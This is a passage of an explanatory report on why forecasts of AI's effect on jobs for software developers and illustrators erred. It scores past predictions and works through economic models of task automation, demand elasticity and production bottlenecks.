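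| Mostaque, mid-2023 | There are no programmers by 2028 | The US had about 2.5 million software developers in early 2026 | Too early to say, but very unlikely |
| Mostaque, July 2023 | Outsourced coders in India up to "level three" are gone by mid-2025 | "Level three" is an industry grade without a clear official equivalent | Too vague to score |
| CVL Economics, January 2024 | AI disrupts about 204,000 US entertainment jobs by 2026 | Film and television lost over 100,000 jobs, mostly for other reasons, and a "disrupted" job can survive | Too vague to score |
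| Acemoglu, 2024 | AI affects 4.6 percent of tasks by about 2034 | Deadline still far ahead | Too early to say |
| CISAC, December 2024 | 24 percent of music creators' revenue is at risk by 2028, and 21 percent of audiovisual creators' | Deadline still ahead, and any test needs an estimate of income without AI | Too early to say |
| World Economic Forum, January 2025 | Graphic designers are among the fastest-declining roles by 2030 and developers among the fastest-growing | US employment has moved in both directions as expected | Too early to say |
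| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90 percent of code by September 2025 and perhaps all of it by March 2026 | Anthropic reported over 90 percent for its own code in September 2026, and Snap 65 percent that April | Wrong |
| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 percent by 2030 | Hiring of young people is weaker in exposed jobs, with no clear rise in unemployment among exposed workers | Too early to say |
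| McKinsey's respondents, 2025 | 32 percent expect AI to reduce headcount within a year | 14 percent reported a reduction | Wrong |
| Suleyman, February 2026 | AI fully automates most computer-based office tasks by August 2027 | Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's own AI research and development work in August 2026 | Too early to say |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2023–33 | Software developers increase by 17.9 percent | Up 1.5 percent in two years | Too early to say |
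| Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2023–33 | Computer programmers decline by 9.6 percent | Probably falling faster than that | Too early to say |
| O*NET, citing official projections for 2022–32 | Graphic designers increase by 3 percent | Down 2 percent by 2024, with a steep fall among employees by May 2025 | Too early to say, but wrong so far |

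## Why forecasts about occupations fail in both directions

Before 2022, most forecasters underestimated what machines would be able to do in art and programming. Since then, many have expected too many jobs to disappear too soon. These later forecasters were often right about what machines would be able to do, but they left out other factors that determine whether workers lose their jobs, such as how many more pictures or programs clients will buy when the price falls.

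### Obstacles that did not last

Frey and Osborne were right in 2013 that nobody could put a theory of taste into code, but wrong to expect this to protect artists for decades. They made the same mistake about coding in 2023, when they forecast that AI would improve little further. Both times, they described the technology of the day well but underestimated how soon engineers would get around its limits, so they predicted too little automation for artists and programmers alike.

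People also tend to judge how hard a task is for a machine by how hard it is for them. Moravec observed that reasoning is easier to automate than seeing and moving, which became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless because they evolved over hundreds of millions of years, even though they take an enormous amount of computation. Abstract reasoning evolved recently and feels hard, but it may need much less computation. Anyone who ranks jobs by how long people take to learn them will therefore expect machines to clean hotel rooms before they write programs.

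Moravec's paradox fits programmers better than illustrators. Programming is formal reasoning, but drawing a convincing dog requires knowing how fur looks and how light falls on it, which is close to the perception that Moravec considered hard. The supply of data explains both cases, because the web had billions of captioned pictures and huge amounts of code, but no comparable record of physical tasks such as making a bed.

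### From exposed tasks to lost jobs

Forecasts that overstate automation often start with a misread exposure score. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Imas gives the example of a weekend project in which Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, scored occupations by how digital they are. The ranking spread on social media as a forecast of job losses, although Karpathy said on his website that it wasn't one.

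Adding up exposed tasks also assumes that automating one task doesn't change the value of the others. Imas describes a model by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb that drops this assumption. They call it the O-ring model, after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, because one bad part can ruin the whole product. A worker divides h hours equally among n tasks, and the quality of each task is the time spent on it multiplied by her productivity, a. Output is the product of all the qualities:

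Y = (ah/n)ⁿ

If a machine takes over k of the tasks and does each at quality θ, the worker has more time for the rest, and output becomes

Y = θᵏ · (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose there are four tasks and ah is 4, so that each task has a quality of 1 and output is 1. If a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend a third more time on each of the other three, and output becomes 2.37θ. If the machine does its task at least 42 percent as well as she did, output rises and she becomes more valuable, even though a quarter of her job is automated. The model exaggerates this benefit for tasks where extra time stops helping, such as a developer's meetings, which don't get a third better when they run a third longer.

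The number of tasks in a job also matters. An employer who automates one task out of twenty still needs someone for the other nineteen, but one who automates a job's only task can save the whole salary, which is a much stronger reason to pay for automation. A staff developer's job is closer to the first case, and a freelance commission for a single picture is closer to the second. Small, self-contained freelance jobs were among the first to disappear, which fits this pattern.

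Papanikolaou, Schmidt and Seegmiller found some support for this in labour-market data. Demand for workers fell as the average exposure of their tasks rose. The distribution of exposure also mattered, because workers whose exposure is concentrated in a few tasks can shift their effort to the others.

### The effect of demand

Even if AI makes every worker more productive, the number of workers can go up or down. Suppose output per worker rises by a factor A and competition brings the price down in proportion, to 1/A of its old level. The price elasticity of demand, e, is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. If e is constant, the quantity sold grows by a factor of Aᵉ. The number of workers needed is the quantity divided by output per worker, so employment changes by the factor

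Aᵉ / A = Aᵉ⁻¹

If AI makes workers 50 percent more productive (A = 1.5), the price falls by a third.

| Elasticity | Change in quantity sold | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +22% | −18% |
| 1 | +50% | 0 |
| 1.5 | +84% | +22% |

Better AI makes the effect on employment larger, whether employment rises or falls. A forecaster who knows exactly how good AI will be, but not how demand will respond, can't tell which will happen.

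The formula also holds only if companies pass on their savings. If they keep part of the savings as profit and lower prices by 18 percent instead of 33, employment falls by about 10 percent even at an elasticity of 1.5.

*AI and Jobs* (Bessen, 2018) derives the same relationship and uses it to explain why employment in American manufacturing grew for so long before it collapsed. Output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, so the industry needed more workers. The broadwoven textile industry had over 300,000 production workers in 1958. By 2011 it had 16,000, partly because of foreign trade.

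He attributes the reversal to falling elasticity of demand. He estimates that it fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. People value a first set of clothes highly and curtains much less. While cloth is expensive, each fall in price makes many new uses affordable, but once most people have all the cloth they want, a lower price adds few sales.

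Several common assumptions about how much buyers value different uses produce this pattern. Under one of the simplest, elasticity is proportional to price, so halving the price halves the elasticity. The table starts from an elasticity of 2 and an employment level of 100.

| Output per worker | Elasticity | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 | 136 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 112 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 72 |

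A forecast that extended the early trend would overestimate employment, and someone who looked only at the last two rows would conclude that automation always destroys jobs. The whole cycle took well over a century in textiles, but an industry could go through it in a few years if AI cuts costs much faster.

Bessen's finding that the elasticities declined is more certain than his estimate of any one of them. He made the estimates by fitting a curve to data from long periods in which incomes, prices and the uses of each product all changed together.

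### How elastic is demand for software and illustration?

Software still seems to be in the growth phase. In his 2026 report, Bessen estimates that US software output grew about 9.3 percent a year, compared with 3.9 percent for output per developer before ChatGPT. If lower prices had caused all of that growth, the elasticity would be about 2.3. But people also bought smartphones and companies moved their business online, which would have raised demand for software even at constant prices. If these changes account for more than about 5.4 of the 9.3 points, the elasticity is below 1.

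An elasticity somewhat above 1 is plausible for software that companies use internally, because so much office work still lacks good software. It is less plausible for consumer apps, which compete for people's limited time. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) finds that more new apps have not led to more use. This is consistent with limited time, but the extra apps may also just be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

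There are no good estimates of how demand for illustration and design responds to price. In *The AI jobs transition framework*, an OpenAI report, Richmond (2026) had the company's GPT-5.4 model estimate how much more of each occupation's output people would buy if it cost 10 percent less. The model's estimates put both graphic designers and software developers among the occupations with the most elastic demand. Richmond calls these estimates rough indicators, and they are a language model's guesses rather than measurements. The estimate for designers also fits poorly with the 7.7 percent fall in the number of employed designers in the year to May 2025.

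Demand for designs could still be elastic, because clients can now make more of them without a designer. Suppose clients used to buy 100 pictures a month, all from illustrators. Image generators then make pictures so cheap that clients use 300 a month, but only 60 of them come from illustrators. Demand for pictures has tripled, while demand for illustrators has fallen by 40 percent. Something similar happened on the stock-image marketplace that Goldberg and Lam studied. The formula Aᵉ⁻¹ assumes that every unit still needs a worker, which is mostly true of software that companies sell or depend on but no longer true of pictures.

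*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) examines how much this assumption matters by simulating AI workers that apply for whole positions alongside people. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, at which the formula predicts more jobs, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points, more because of reduced hiring than dismissals. With an elasticity of 4, it rises by only 0.7 points, because companies grow enough to employ both people and AI. AI does about a third of the work in both cases. The exact numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions, but if AI can fill new positions too, demand has to be far more elastic to protect people's jobs.

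### The bottleneck limit

The productivity factor A is often much smaller than a demonstration of AI suggests, because the tasks AI doesn't speed up limit the total gain. Suppose coding takes a share s of an engineer's time and AI removes a share r of that. The same output then takes 1 − sr of the original time, so output per engineer rises by at most the factor

1 / (1 − sr)

If coding takes 30 percent of the time and AI removes 90 percent of that coding time, the work still takes 73 percent as long, so the maximum gain is a factor of 1 / 0.73, or about 1.37. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the gain would be only a factor of about 1.43.

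The 30 percent figure comes from *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues, 2026), which studied 22 developers at the software company SAP. The developers spent 29 percent of their time writing code, 17 percent in meetings and 14 percent debugging. Other studies give very different shares. Microsoft developers surveyed for *Time Warp* (2025) reported spending about 11 percent of their week on coding, which would limit the gain to a factor of 1.11. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites research that puts the share above 60 percent, but that research counts debugging and reorganising existing code as coding. A share of 60 percent would limit the gain to a factor of 2.17.

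This limit also restricts how much employment can change. Under the demand formula, a 1.37-fold gain makes employment fall 15 percent if the elasticity is 0.5 and rise 17 percent if it is 1.5. Someone who sees AI write 90 percent of the code and expects a tenfold gain will predict a far larger fall or rise.

The real gain can also be smaller than the limit, because AI creates new work. If checking AI-written code takes 10 percent of the original time, the gain drops from 1.37 to 1.20. In METR's 2025 experiment, experienced developers were slower with AI.

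Demirer and his co-authors measured how much the gains from AI coding tools shrink between writing code and releasing software. Among developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, lines of code rose 17.3-fold, commits (saved sets of changes) rose 2.8-fold, and releases rose only 1.3-fold.

The researchers explain the pattern with a low elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily AI's output can replace human effort. They estimate it at 0.25. Steele and Cruz use the standard formula for combining two such inputs, which in its simplest form, with equal weights, is

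Y = (½Xᵖ + ½Hᵖ)^(1/p), with p = 1 − 1/σ

Here X is AI's contribution, H is human effort and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is 0.25, p is −3. If X and H start equal, doubling X raises output by 21 percent, and an unlimited amount of X raises it by only 26 percent. This is a simplification, because software production has several such stages in a row.

The study was observational, since developers chose when to adopt the tools. It also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use.

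### When bottlenecks give way

Narayanan and Kapoor divide software work into three layers, "decide-execute-deliver", and locate the bottlenecks in deciding what to build and delivering a result that someone will take responsibility for. Engineers move between all three layers throughout a project. Fortune (2026) describes a slide in which Narayanan presents execution as a hamburger patty that gets thinner while the buns grow.

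The outer layers can grow because customers come to expect more. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives the example of a chat feature, which a few years ago only had to pass messages between people. Users now expect to see an AI system's answer appear as the system generates it, so the feature takes more work to specify and build.

Narayanan and Kapoor think computer programmers only execute, whereas software developers do more of the deciding and delivering. If they are right, AI should hurt programmers more. The official counts fit that prediction, although the line between the two occupations is blurred.

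By this account, illustrators are much less protected than software engineers, because bottleneck tasks protect only the people who do them. An illustrator also decides on an idea, draws it and delivers a picture that is accurate and can legally be published. But a magazine's art director already writes the brief, chooses between sketches and approves the result. If she uses an image generator, she still does the bottleneck tasks and no longer needs the illustrator. Most clients of software firms can't judge whether a program is secure, so they still need an engineer. Designers who manage a company's whole visual identity are in a similar position to these engineers, which may be why large freelance contracts held up better than contracts for single logos.

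Some bottlenecks will disappear as AI improves. Demirer told MIT Sloan that some are "truly technical and mechanical tasks" that people do only because AI is bad at them. Debugging is a likely example. If AI removed 90 percent of the debugging as well as the coding at SAP, the maximum gain would rise from about 1.35 to 1.63. AI could also write code that needs less review.

Other bottlenecks come from rules. Richmond notes that court reporters are among the occupations most exposed to AI, but that in most jurisdictions a person must certify each transcript. Better AI doesn't remove that requirement, though a change in the law could.

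The hardest case is deciding what to build. In *No Silver Bullet*, a 1986 essay, the computer scientist Fred Brooks called this the essential difficulty of software and attributed the rest to clumsy tools. He argued that AI would help only with the rest and so would not make programmers ten times as productive, since that would require clumsy tools to account for at least nine tenths of the work. His forecast held for decades, but it depends on machines being unable to help with the essential part. Claude's rising success on Anthropic's most open-ended tasks suggests that machines are beginning to help with it. Anyone who now treats deciding what to build as permanently human risks repeating Frey and Osborne's mistake about creativity.

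### Slow adoption and resistance to AI art

Forecasts also predict displacement too early when people don't want to use a tool that works. Otis College interviewed an art director whose video game studio bans AI, partly because fans are "pretty aggressively not into it". The contracts that ended the 2023 strikes by Hollywood writers and actors limit how studios can use AI. Publishers and studios also face legal risks if AI output infringes copyright or breaks an agreement with a client.

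Artists also slow adoption. One 3D animator told Otis College that they avoided using AI for ideas because they feared unknowingly copying another artist's work. Sceptical artists can give up on a tool after two failed prompts, when an enthusiast would keep trying. Otis College contrasts this with software, where employers judge developers by what they ship and few people care who wrote the code. Resistance therefore explains exaggerated forecasts about artists better than those about developers.

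Audience objections protect some artists much better than others. Game fans look closely at the art and know who made it, but hardly anyone asks who drew the picture on a leaflet. On one stock-image marketplace, buyers tended to choose AI images even though the site labelled them as AI. Netflix told shareholders in 2026 that its use of AI focused on advertising and merchandising rather than its programmes, which suggests companies start where audiences are least likely to object.

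### Hidden losses and outside shocks

Some observers make the opposite mistake of underestimating displacement because they look at averages. The BCG Henderson Institute points out that the US had 17 million more jobs a decade after Frey and Osborne's 2013 forecast. That is a good answer to predictions of mass unemployment, but it doesn't show what happened to illustrators.

Totals for a single occupation can mislead in the same way. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) studied large multinational firms that adopted GitHub Copilot. It used the dates on which existing software contracts came up for review, which affected when firms adopted Copilot but had been set for other reasons. Simply comparing adopters with other firms would be unreliable, since firms that plan to hire fewer juniors may also be keener on AI. Adoption narrowed entry-level hiring and increased demand for experience,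 without broad job losses. In earlier experiments, AI had raised novices' productivity the most, so making workers more productive doesn't necessarily make employers want more of them.

The study covers only the first coding assistants, and juniors these firms turned down may have found work elsewhere. But its findings match the payroll data on young developers. In creative work, the equivalent gap is freelancers, who lost commissions before staff designers lost jobs but aren't counted in payroll statistics.

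Outside shocks can make a forecast look better or worse than it was. Anyone who predicted in early 2022 that AI would cut software hiring would have seen postings collapse within a year, mostly for other reasons. The end of the streaming boom made forecasts of lost film jobs look better in the same way. A boom would instead hide real displacement. Shocks make a few years of employment data a poor test of any forecast, though they don't bias forecasts in one direction.

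### Forecasters' incentives

People who sell AI to employers benefit if employers believe it can replace staff, and they made many of the boldest forecasts about programmers. Companies that sell to engineers have the opposite interest. GitLab makes tools for software teams, and its share price had roughly halved in a year. It predicts more software and more people building it. Willison (2026) hopes this is right but advises taking GitLab's view "with a big grain of salt", because its business depends on growth in software engineering.

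An AI company can also benefit from either kind of forecast, because a warning makes its product sound powerful and reassurance makes the product easier for the public to accept. Anthropic's chief executive warned that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear. Richmond's report for OpenAI emphasises that many exposed jobs are more likely to change or grow than to be automated soon. It puts 18 percent of US jobs at higher short-term risk of automation and expects that 12 percent could grow. Knowing who made a forecast is therefore not enough to correct it.

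Financial incentives also explain less of the error in these forecasts than they seem to. Frey and Osborne had no AI product to sell when they rated illustrators as safe, and Altman, who did, was more accurate about them in 2022. Attention probably matters as much as money. Karpathy gained nothing obvious when people misread his ranking, but a list of jobs that AI will supposedly eliminate spreads much further than an explanation of what exposure means.

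### Systems that could do whole jobs

The main objection to learning from past errors is that past machines automated only parts of jobs. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that had since disappeared largely because of automation. That record may be a poor guide if AI can do every task in a job. The demand formula would then not apply, because selling more of a product creates no work for people if machines make all of it. Bessen made the same point, and it is partly why he limited his analysis to 10 or 20 years from 2018.

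The bottleneck formula also implies that a job could disappear suddenly. Suppose a job has ten tasks of equal length and AI takes them over completely, one at a time. After five tasks, the worker produces twice as much as before. After nine, she produces ten times as much, and after the tenth, the employer doesn't need her. A reader of Imas's article drew the same conclusion about the O-ring model, writing that workers become more and more valuable "until suddenly, you're not". Years of rising pay and employment would therefore be weak evidence that a job is safe.

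Illustration partly supports the objection. A commission for a single picture is a small but complete job, and in 2022 image generators could do many such jobs from start to finish. Freelance job posts for image work fell 17 percent soon afterwards. Coding assistants could not do all of a developer's work, and developers kept their jobs.

The objection is weaker when applied to timing. Even if an AI system could do all of a developer's work, a company would still have to be willing to rely on it, and someone would still have to answer for its failures. Past forecasters misjudged adoption, law and customers' tastes, and better AI doesn't make those easier to predict. But these obstacles may only delay the change, and the evidence about developers so far comes from systems that still needed an engineer.
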